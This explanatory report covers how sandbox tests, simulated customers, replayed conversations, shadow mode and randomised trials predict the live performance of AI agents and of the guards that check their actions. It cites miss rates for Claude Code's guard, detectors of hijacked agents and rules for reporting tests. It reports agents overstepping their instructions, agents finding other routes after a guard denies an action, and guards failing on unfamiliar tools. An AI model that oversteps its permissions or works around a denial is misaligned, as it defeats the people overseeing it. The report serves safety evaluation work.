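A few staged tests have roughly predicted live results. Tests with simulated customers correctly identified the best and worst of four versions of a bank's support agent. OpenAI also replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast how often a new model would misbehave, and the forecasts were fairly accurate. There is less evidence on safeguards, because developers can stage a dangerous action at any time but have to wait for one to happen in live use.

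### Simulated customers at Nubank

Nubank, a Brazilian digital bank, has a support agent that answers questions about card deliveries and reissues cards. Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026), in *Screen Before You Serve*, studied four versions of it that had already served customers. They compared 250 simulated conversations with 1,000 real ones for each version. The simulated ones worked like this:

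1. A simulator called Snowglobe created customers with different goals and ways of writing. The researchers had set aside 4,000 other real conversations for configuring it.
2. A language model played each customer and replied to whatever the agent wrote.
3. When the agent called a tool, the simulator intercepted the call and made up a plausible result, so nothing reached the bank's systems.
4. Another model marked the conversation pass or fail on five points, such as whether the agent had checked the delivery data. It marked the real conversations in the same way.

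| Version | Average failure rate, simulated | Average failure rate, real |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.1% | 40.8% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 43.7% |
| 3 | 33.8% | 36.3% |
| 4 | 30.3% | 29.7% |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.74. Version 4 was best and version 2 worst in both, but versions 1 and 3 changed places. They were almost tied in simulation but clearly differed in real conversations, by 4.5 points. The simulator also made version 2 look about 12 points worse than it was.

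Building the simulation carefully seems to have mattered. Alcobaça and colleagues also tried just prompting one model to play the customer and another to invent the tool results. The resulting scores had a correlation of −0.09 with the real scores and ranked the best version last. But Snowglobe's simulated customers were not very lifelike, since they typically wrote 111 words per conversation and real customers wrote 19.

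Four versions are too few to establish that the Snowglobe simulator can rank agents. Four versions can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those match the real order at least as well as Snowglobe's did, so a random ranking would do at least as well one time in six.

### What the live tests at Nubank add

The bank then used the simulator to develop a successor that handles a wider range of card requests. In simulation, the last of its five versions had the fewest unnecessary transfers to human staff, at 16.0% compared with 22.4% for the first. In a live A/B test, the new agent raised the self-service rate, the share of sessions in which customers finish without asking for a person, by 4.90 percentage points. This result doesn't test the simulator's prediction, because the live test compared the new agent with the old delivery agent, while the simulation compared versions of the new agent with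 each other.

In another round, the bank ran more than 16,000 simulated conversations to compare 29 configurations of models that it could host itself. It chose Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, which had mixed results against the existing model, GPT-5.2:

| What the agent got wrong | GPT-5.2 | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering the customer's details | 3.6% | 0.4% |
| Reissuing a card | 25.2% | 25.4% |
| Looking up the card's status | 2.4% | 35.2% |
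| Completing the conversation | 37.6% | 22.6% |

The developers revised the prompt to reduce the status failures before testing the model on customers. In the live A/B test, self-service rose by 8.82 points (95% confidence interval 7.95 to 9.69), and customer satisfaction did not clearly change. The simulation did not predict a gain of that size, but it revealed a serious weakness before any customer encountered it.

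Only agents that did well in simulation reached a live test, so nobody knows how the rejected ones would have performed. Some may have been better than the one the bank chose. The bank would have to test a few rejected agents live to find out how often the simulator rejects good ones.

The study also measured service quality, not prevented harm. A higher self-service rate could accompany more harm, since an agent that reissued a card to anyone who asked would transfer fewer people. Alcobaça and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the bank's underlying systems, lasting changes to records, or side effects, which determine whether a block or reversal works in time.

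### Forecasts from replayed conversations

OpenAI's replay method, which forecast "calculator hacking" badly, was more accurate for most other kinds of misbehaviour. Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases and tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. For GPT-5.4, they finalised their forecasts before looking at the rates after release. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of 1.5-fold across the releases. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000 replies, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15.

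Replay, which used an ordinary sample of conversations, was especially good at predicting whether a kind of prohibited content would become more or less common. Among kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test, a set of deliberately hard prompts that had caused trouble before.

On average, replay predicted GPT-5.4's rates of misbehaviour no better than simply assuming that the new model would misbehave exactly as often as the last one. It came closer than that assumption for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Its advantage was clearer where the rate had changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of 11 cases. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and real rates, but part of that probably reflects common problems staying common and rare ones staying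 rare.

OpenAI says replay cannot measure behaviour that occurs less often than about once in 200,000 messages. Many of the harms that safeguards are meant to prevent may be rarer than that.

When an unreleased model replays agent sessions, real tool calls could cause the harm that the test is supposed to forecast, so Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulating model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only network services.

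To test the simulation's realism, a judge model tried to pick the real ending from a pair of endings to the same session, one real and one simulated. The simulated ending fooled the judge 11.6% of the time without the extra information and 49.5% of the time with it, about what guessing would produce. When GPT-5.4 replayed its own sessions, it also misbehaved about as often as it had in reality. That supports the simulation's accuracy for a model already in use, but a new model may call tools in ways that don't appear in the old sessions.

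### One guard, five miss rates

The fullest comparison of how a safeguard performs in staged tests and in real use is of the guard in Claude Code. Anthropic and others have measured in five ways how often it misses dangerous actions.

| What the guard had to catch | Staged or real | Number | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts to leak data | Staged | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Attacks that Apollo Research inserted into records of real coding sessions | Staged | Not published | 7% |
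| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | Staged | 1,053 | 11% |
| Actions in which an agent overstepped its instructions | Real | 52 | 17% |
| Dangerous actions in deliberately ambiguous tasks | Staged | 142 | 81% |

Anthropic changed the guard between some of these tests, so the test cases alone don't explain the differences in miss rate. Still, the differences are too large to treat any one figure as the guard's overall miss rate.

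Anthropic says the 52 real actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be harder for a guard to catch. With only 52 cases, about nine misses are compatible with a true miss rate anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic also used these cases to tune the guard's first stage, so the guard may do worse on new ones.

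The 81% comes from *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test that uses 128 prompts in which the user's goal is clear but the scope is not, such as a request to clean up branches that doesn't specify which ones. According to BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the system missed 115 of 142 dangerous actions and blocked 22 of 111 harmless ones. Claude Code lets the agent edit files inside a project without a check, and 93 of the 253 actions never reached the guard. The guard still missed 70.3% of the dangerous actions that did reach it. Since every prompt was deliberately ambiguous, the live rate is probably lower than 81%. But the test shows that developers have to count the actions that bypass a guard as well as those it wrongly allows.

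Staged test results can differ just as sharply for other guards. In *Owner-Harm*, Zhang and Jiang (2026) tested a guard that caught all 176 harmful scenarios in the AgentHarm benchmark but only 4 of 27 attacks in another benchmark, AgentDojo. They attribute the gap to hand-written rules that did not work with a different set of tools. A developer could not have predicted either score from the other, and so would have had little reason to trust either as a forecast of live use.

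False alarms are much easier to measure on real traffic than missed dangerous actions, because harmless actions are plentiful. Anthropic's guard blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by employees. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar guard for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. Real traffic contained too few dangerous actions, so the researchers used invented cases. The guard caught 90.3% of the invented cases in which the agent overstepped its instructions. The researchers report no live miss rate to compare with that figure.

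Anthropic compared human approval with the guard in a staged test and in live sessions, and both comparisons favored the guard. In the staged test, the paid testers missed almost eight times as many dangerous commands as the guard did. In live sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, serious unrequested harm was about 2.6 times as common with manual approval as with the guard. The live ratio could be misleading, though, if those systems flag one kind of session more readily than the other.

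### From recorded actions to full release

A developer can move a guard from the sandbox to live use in stages, each exposing it to more real conditions.

| Stage | What happens when the guard flags an action | What it can reveal | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of recorded actions | Nothing, because the session is over | Which real actions the guard would flag | What the agent and user would have done after a block |
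| Shadow mode | The guard logs its decision and the action goes ahead | False alarms, delays and missing information on current traffic | The effects of a block |
| Limited release | The guard blocks the action for a small group | Retries, workarounds and complaints | Whether other users would behave the same way |
| Random assignment | The guard blocks the action in one randomly chosen group | How much the guard changes the amount of harm | Its effect on harm too rare to count |

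Suppose that in a recorded session, an agent looks up an order, refunds the wrong one, and emails the customer that the money is on its way. In a replay, the guard blocks the refund, but the recording still continues to the email. A live agent might have asked the customer which order they meant, or given the same amount as store credit using a tool that the guard doesn't check. The customer might have rephrased the request or given up. After the first block, the recording no longer matches what would have happened in a live session.

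Let w be the probability that an agent causes the same harm by another route after a block. Then:

share of harm prevented = share flagged × (1 − w)

If a guard flags 90% of harmful refunds in a replay, but 40% of those flagged go through anyway (w = 0.4), it prevents only 54% of the harm. Replay can estimate the 90% but not w.

Live agents often find another way to proceed after a denial. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of the denials it received at OpenAI. Claude Code tells the agent not to work around a block and brings in the user after three denials in a row or 20 in a session.

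A guard can also cause new problems. *AgentGuard* (2026) compared 300 guarded runs of a coding agent with unguarded runs. Reviewers found that the guard had prevented an abnormal action in 129 runs. In 25 others it stopped the agent from completing harmless work, in six it led to abnormal behaviour that the unguarded agent had not shown, and in one it did both. Agents vary from run to run, so some of these differences might have appeared without a guard, but a replay could not have shown any of them.

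### What shadow mode and early releases reveal

In shadow mode, a guard must decide with only the information available at that moment, and it encounters requests its developers had not thought of. Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Guardrail*, describe a guard at Uber that checks whether messages fall within a customer-facing agent's job. They ran it in shadow mode to find legitimate requests missing from its list of permitted ones, and added them. On their benchmark, the finished guard allowed 4.7% of the messages it should have blocked. They call its error rates in production "very low" but give no numbers, so outsiders cannot tell how well the benchmark predicted them.

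*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (Wu, 2026) describes a small deployment in more detail. The system looks for reports in which an agent has turned an internal error into plausible but false text, but it doesn't block actions. In offline tests, it caught all six known failures and raised no false alarms on four sound reports, but it missed all four failures of a new kind. On its first live run, it raised a false alarm about star ratings that appeared repeatedly in sound reports. About ten sources used such ratings, so the alarm would have returned every day. Wu fixed the fault, and the next 26 days in shadow mode produced no alarms.

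Wu wrote down the conditions for switching the system on before looking at the shadow-mode data, to avoid choosing conditions the system already met. Checking the switch beforehand revealed that it was not connected, so turning it on would have changed nothing. Then, on the first day of real operation, the system added its findings to the daily report too late to affect the score they were meant to change. Shadow mode could not expose that fault because findings are supposed to have no effect in shadow mode.

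Over the 12 recorded days of real operation, the system raised no alarms. The share of alarms that were correct was therefore 0 ÷ 0, which Wu reports as undefined. Calling that a perfect record would mean treating the absence of alarms as evidence that the system works.

Shadow mode is poor at finding dangerous actions that a guard misses, because nobody reviews most of what the guard allows. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous and the guard misses 20% of those, a reviewer who checked 10,000 randomly chosen allowed actions would find about two misses. Shadow mode also raises an ethical problem, since the guard may flag a destructive command that then runs anyway. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping the existing safeguard on and enforcing the new guard's decisions on the most destructive commands from the start.

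Limited release usually begins with employees, as it did at OpenAI and Anthropic. Anthropic later offered its guard to customers as an option, then made it the default for new sessions on some plans in August 2026, but left it optional for large organisations at first. Early users can report problems that don't appear in any log. But employees and volunteers may be more skilled or more forgiving than later users, and their tasks may differ.

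Statistics from early users also need care. Anthropic reports that the guard blocked something in about 10% of sessions at the software company Gusto, and presents this as evidence that it is doing useful work. But with a false alarm rate of 0.4% per tool call, a session with 26 harmless calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one block:

1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 0.10

Gusto's figure could therefore consist of prevented harm, false alarms or a mixture. Someone would have to review the blocked actions to find out.

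### Random assignment when serious harm is rare

Researchers can assign safeguards at random without risking live harm if they stage the dangerous actions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) assigned people to approve actions one by one, rely mainly on automatic review, or write their own rules for the agent. Among the first 94 eligible participants, self-written rules blocked 25.0 percentage points less overreach (actions beyond what the user had authorised) than approval prompts did. The confidence interval was wide, from 9.8 to 40.2 points, partly because only 16 people wrote rules.

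Participants in the approval group refused about 60% of the overreaching actions they saw in prompts, while Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands. The tasks and prompts differed, so each figure could be right for its own setting, but a developer could not assume that either would hold for live users.

A live trial of serious harm is harder to justify. In the earlier example, a guard would halve a harm rate of one in 10,000 sessions, and detecting that takes about 470,000 sessions in each group. The group with the old guard would suffer about 47 serious harms and the other about 24. If the new guard works as hoped, giving it to everyone would have prevented about 23 of those harms. If it is worse, giving it to everyone would cause more harm, and the developer might never discover why. A trial is easiest to defend when there is real doubt about which safeguard is better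 and the developer will end the trial once that doubt is gone.

A developer who checks the results every week and stops at the first significant difference will too often declare a winner when there is no real difference. The usual solution is to schedule a few checks in advance and require stronger evidence at each one.

Getting consent is also difficult. A company can ask its users to take part, but the people an agent harms may be somebody else's customers, like those who arrived to collect cars that PocketOS's clients had no record of. One compromise is to require human approval for irreversible actions in both groups and randomise the safeguard only for other actions, but the trial would then not test the safeguard on the actions that could do the most damage.

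It usually makes sense to assign whole users and not single sessions, because someone who gets used to clicking "approve" in one session will carry the habit into the next. But sessions by the same person tend to resemble each other, so they provide less information. If each user has m sessions and the correlation between them is ρ, the trial needs more sessions by a factor of:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

With 20 sessions per user and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 1.95. Each group would then need about 917,000 sessions.

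Anthropic's method of swapping the text of one prompt could make live trials much smaller. A developer could show fake dangerous prompts to consenting users while they work on their own projects, and randomly vary how the prompts look. Detecting a rise in refusals from 14% to 30% would take only about 100 users in each group. The trial would measure r, the probability of a correct response, under nearly normal conditions. However, users who knew that some prompts were fake might read all of them more carefully or assume that the alarming ones were tests.

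## How can a sandbox result support a claim about live use?

Few developers can run a large live trial, so most have to draw conclusions about live use from sandbox results. The weakest-link rule helps them identify what evidence their claim is missing. A statistical method called transportability helps them adjust a rate measured in one setting to apply to another.

### The weakest-link rule

Singh and colleagues propose this rule for deciding how far a test supports a claim:

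1. State the claim about live use.
2. List every kind of evidence whose failure would be enough to invalidate the claim. Singh and colleagues define 15 kinds, such as how fully the testers recorded what happened.
3. Grade each kind as strong, moderate, weak or absent for that claim. If nobody can tell how good the evidence is, count it as absent.
4. Give the claim the lowest of those grades:

support for the claim = min(grade₁, grade₂, … gradeₙ)

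In Singh and colleagues' third example, an agent does well in WebArena, which uses self-hosted websites, and ToolSandbox, which uses simulated tools that retain the effects of earlier actions. The developer claims that these results show the agent can use real accounts safely. Singh and colleagues assume that the testers kept complete records but left planted instructions and irreversible actions out of the tests.

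| Evidence the claim needs | Grade |
|---|---|
| Complete records of what the agent did | Strong |
| Other testers can repeat the test | Strong |
| Tests with hostile content | Weak |
| Consequences in the sandbox match those in live use | Weak |
| Permission checks limit what the agent can do with real accounts | Absent |

The lowest grade among the kinds of evidence sets how well the result supports the claim. Here, evidence about permissions on real accounts is absent, so the result doesn't support the claim, and running thousands more sandbox tasks wouldn't change that. If the testers checked those permissions and earned a strong grade, support would rise only to weak, because two other kinds of evidence are weak. They would have to improve both to raise it further.

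The same result can strongly support a narrower claim, that the agent completes these tasks with the tools and permissions it had in the sandbox. This claim needs no evidence about real accounts because it doesn't cover them. A developer who keeps the broad claim can't leave out a kind of evidence just because its grade is inconvenient.

Both the grades and the list of evidence a claim needs are judgements, so two reviewers could disagree about either. The result also isn't a probability. "Absent" doesn't mean the agent is dangerous, and even a full set of strong grades doesn't prove it is safe, because parts that work separately can fail together. A claim with one weak grade gets the same result as a claim with ten, so Singh and colleagues recommend keeping the full list of grades alongside the lowest one.

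Adding a safeguard can change which evidence a claim needs. If payment software is set to refuse refunds above $750, the claim that the agent can't issue a larger one depends on whether the software enforces the limit and whether the agent can get around it, rather than on the model's judgement. If the software relies on the agent to report the amount, the claim still depends on the agent reporting it correctly.

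### Adjusting a result for a different mix

Suppose researchers test a treatment in Los Angeles and want to know how well it would work in New York, where people are older on average. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, use this example to explain transportability, the conditions under which an effect measured in one population can be calculated for another. If age is the only difference that matters, the researchers can take the effect in each age group in Los Angeles, multiply it by that group's share of New York's population, and add up the results:

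P\*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) × P\*(z)

Here x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The asterisk marks New York, and "do" means the researchers assigned the treatment, as in a randomised trial.

Statisticians have adjusted rates in this way for more than a century. Pearl and Bareinboim worked out when the adjustment is valid. The measured groups must capture every difference between the two populations that alters the effect, and they must exist before the treatment begins. Sorting users by how many approval prompts they have seen would break the second condition if the safeguard being tested changes the number of prompts.

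The following numbers for a guard are illustrative.

| Type of hazard | Share the guard catches | Share of hazards in the test | Share of hazards in live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 98% | 95% | 60% |
| Unfamiliar | 60% | 5% | 40% |

share caught in the test = 0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.60 = 96%

expected share caught in live use = 0.60 × 0.98 + 0.40 × 0.60 = 83%

The guard would miss about 4% of hazards in the test and 17% in live use, even though its miss rate for each type is the same in both.

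Reweighting also magnifies the uncertainty in small groups. If only 50 of the test's 1,000 hazards were unfamiliar and the guard caught 30 of them, its true catch rate for unfamiliar hazards could be anywhere from about 46% to 72%. The estimated catch rate in live use could then be anywhere from 77% to 88%, even if the assumed mix of familiar and unfamiliar hazards is exactly right.

The estimate is too high if the guard catches a smaller share of unfamiliar hazards in live use than it did in the test. If that share falls from 60% to 30%, the guard catches 71% of all live hazards, and if it falls to zero, the guard catches 59%. Reweighting can't detect this drop because it uses the catch rates from the test.

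A safeguard's detection rate can collapse when it encounters unfamiliar tools. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (2026) tests a simple rule that judges a tool call by looking up the tool's name. The rule flagged 137 of 143 unsafe cases when the name had appeared in its training data, and none of 209 when it hadn't. Even with familiar names, the rule did not work as a guard, because it also flagged 64 of 68 safe cases.

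Grouping by the wrong characteristic can also mislead. Pearl and Bareinboim imagine researchers who have no record of age and use language skills as a stand-in. If New Yorkers learn the language younger, the two cities can differ in language skills but not in age, and the researchers should make no adjustment. A developer who sorts hazards by tool name takes a similar risk. A wrongful refund supported by a forged receipt uses a familiar tool but may be unlike any case the guard has handled.

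Pearl and Bareinboim show that the same data can fit two situations that call for different formulas, so researchers can't choose a formula from the data alone. They also need to know why the populations differ. Pearl and Bareinboim propose drawing a diagram of causes and effects and marking every point where the populations might differ, so that others can challenge the assumptions.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) applies similar conditions to machine-learning models. The test must include every group found in live use, and behaviour within each group must stay the same. For example, if a model receives outdated records of users' activity, reweighting can correct for a different mix of users but not for the outdated records. A guard that reads old order records would have the same problem.

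### Which results carry over best?

Results that depend on fewer features of the test are more likely to hold in live use. The table lists results from most to least likely to hold.

| Result from the sandbox | What must be true in live use |
|---|---|
| A limit outside the model stops an action | The limit is in place, and the agent has no way around it |
| A safeguard fails in a particular way | The same steps are still possible |
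| One safeguard does better than another | The better one stays ahead on the live mix of hazards |
| A safeguard catches a certain percentage of hazards | The mix, the rate within each group and the scoring all match |
| No harm occurs | Nothing that the testers left out can cause harm |

An agent can't take an action it lacks permission for, even if the model is wrong about the situation, the user approves the action or an attacker writes instructions for it. This holds for both familiar and unfamiliar hazards, so it doesn't matter if their proportions change in live use. Testers can also check the restriction directly by using the agent's live credentials to attempt the forbidden action on a spare record.

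Developers may think an agent lacks a permission that it actually has, as PocketOS did with its Railway token. The Daily WTF's *empty pockets* quotes the founder, Jer Crane, as writing that the company would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. Similarly, in the misconfigured security tests in which models reached real companies, the testers believed that the environments had no internet access.

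A failure in a test shows that something can go wrong, but showing how often it will takes far more evidence. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of two customer-service settings, makes this distinction about its own results. It says its rates may not apply elsewhere, but presents as more general the finding that a widely used way of scoring agents can miss a serious type of failure.

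Some failures exist only in the sandbox. A guard that missed the error in Chen Silva's refund would do no harm in a shop whose payments all go through Stripe, because Stripe would not send the money to a different card. Test conditions such as time limits, step limits and pop-ups can also make an agent fail a task it could otherwise complete, according to *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026).

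Rankings are less dependable. If two safeguards face the same unrealistic test, many of its flaws affect both, and the better one may still come out ahead. But a change in the mix can reverse the order. Suppose a second guard catches 94% of familiar hazards and 80% of unfamiliar ones:

| | First guard | Second guard |
|---|---|---|
| Test mix (5% unfamiliar) | 96% | 93% |
| Live mix (40% unfamiliar) | 83% | 88% |

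The second guard is better when more than about 17% of hazards are unfamiliar. A developer who knew only the test totals would choose the wrong guard.

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, found a similar reversal among models that screen chat messages for harmful requests. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest score on prompts from public collections, classifying 91.0% correctly. On 145 new prompts, which often disguised a harmful request as ordinary professional work, it classified 33.8% correctly and fell behind four models it had outscored on the public prompts.

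LlamaGuard-3-1B scored highest on the new prompts, at 51.0%, but nearly all of those prompts were harmful, which favours a model that rejects more of everything. In the full test, it wrongly rejected about 36% of the harmless prompts, compared with 9% for Qwen3Guard, so it isn't necessarily the better choice. The new prompts may have been harder as well as less familiar, so unfamiliarity may not explain the whole drop.

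*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) measures how rankings change as tools become unfamiliar. The detectors look for signs of an attack in records of finished sessions. The scores below are AUCs, the same measure used for the sepsis model, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| What the detector uses | All tool names familiar | No tool names familiar |
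|---|---|---|
| The order of tool calls, plus general behaviour | 0.936 | 0.674 |
| How often the agent calls each tool, plus general behaviour | 0.879 | 0.787 |
| General behaviour only, such as session length | 0.830 | 0.830 |

The detectors' ranking reversed completely as the share of familiar tool names fell, with the first two losing their advantage somewhere between 78% and 48%. Abbasi and colleagues fixed much of the problem by hiding some tool names during training, which raised the first detector's score with no familiar names from 0.674 to 0.794. They would have had no reason to try this if they had tested only with familiar tools.

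A ranking of guards can also depend on whether they judge users' messages or models' replies. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) added retrieved documents to the text that several guards judged, and counted how often their verdicts changed. The guard with the second most stable verdicts on users' messages had the least stable verdicts on models' replies.

Absolute rates depend on everything that can change a ranking, and on how testers choose and score the hazards. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) warns that its violation rates are higher than routine use would produce because its scenarios were deliberately difficult. An alarm threshold can also fail when tool names are unfamiliar. With a threshold set on training data, the detector that used the order of tool calls wrongly flagged 4.5% of harmless sessions when all the tool names were familiar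 and 73.7% when none were.

A guard sometimes remains effective with unfamiliar tools. *Trust No Tool* (2026) set a guard's threshold on 200 familiar cases, allowing it to flag 5% of the harmless ones. The guard then caught 99.5% of 1,040 harmful episodes from two other benchmarks, which used 17 families of tools it had never seen. The best competing method caught 18.5%. However, this second test included no harmless episodes, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the guard would raise with unfamiliar tools. The guard's detection rates were lowest for social media (83%) and online shopping and delivery (87%), so an online shop shouldn't rely on the average.

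Testers can check whether a correction still works before they report a rate. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) adjusts an AI judge's scores using a smaller set of more trustworthy scores, then tests whether the same adjustment suits each new system. It didn't suit a system called "Unhelpful", so the method reported no absolute score for it. A guard's developer could likewise wait to publish a live estimate until a sample of live cases supports it.

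A claim that no harm will occur is the least likely to hold in live use, because a single overlooked hazard can disprove it. Even if a test represents live use perfectly and the agent passes every run, the agent could still sometimes fail. The rule of three puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about three divided by the number of runs, with 95% confidence. Attackers also search for whatever the testers left out. A developer can defend a narrower claim, such as that the agent's credentials don't allow it to delete orders, because other people can check the permission.

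### What a test report must state

Singh and colleagues suggest that a sandbox claim should name the system, the environment, the assumptions, the way testers measured the result and the scenarios they ran. For the illustrative guard, such a claim might read:

In November 2026, version 4 of the guard blocked 931 of 950 familiar wrongful refunds and 30 of 50 unfamiliar ones. The test used imitation payment tools and included no hostile content. Nobody tested how staff respond to a block or whether the shop could recover a mistaken refund.

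This is more useful than "the guard is 96% effective", because a shop with a different mix can reweight the two rates. It also makes clear that the test measured d, but not r or s, in the model of prevented harm. A full report should include:

- **The exact versions tested.** The report should list the model, prompts, tools and guard settings, along with the test date and any changes that would make the result out of date.
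- **The environment.** Readers need to know which tools were imitations, what the testers reset and whether anything else could change the records. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* recommends attaching these conditions to the claim itself, so that anyone who repeats the claim repeats them too.
- **Results for each group.** The report should give the number of hazards and failures of each type, explain how the testers sorted them, and state what share of the tools the guard had seen before.
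- **The harmless cases.** In one of Abbasi and colleagues' tests, with attacks in 2% of sessions, the share of correct alarms ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% depending only on which harmless sessions they included. They recommend reporting false alarms separately for each type and calculating the share of correct alarms for several realistic attack rates. None of the 11 earlier evaluations they reviewed had varied the attack rate.
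- **The threshold.** Testers should state whether they fixed it before seeing the test results. If they adjusted it afterwards, the guard will probably do worse on new cases.
- **The attackers.** The report should state whether testers used a fixed list of attacks or let people study the guard and try again.
- **How the testers checked the scoring.** *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes giving the scoring software a final state already known to be correct, to see whether it passes. This wasn't possible on a second benchmark, whose software gave outsiders no way to set up such a state.
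- **Excluded and unfinished runs.** The report should count runs that hit a time or step limit, actions that never reached the guard, and cases in which the agent got stuck before it could do harm.
- **The logs.** With the full record of each run, an outsider can check whether a reported failure came from the guard, the agent or the sandbox, and whether a reported success involved any harm that the scoring missed.
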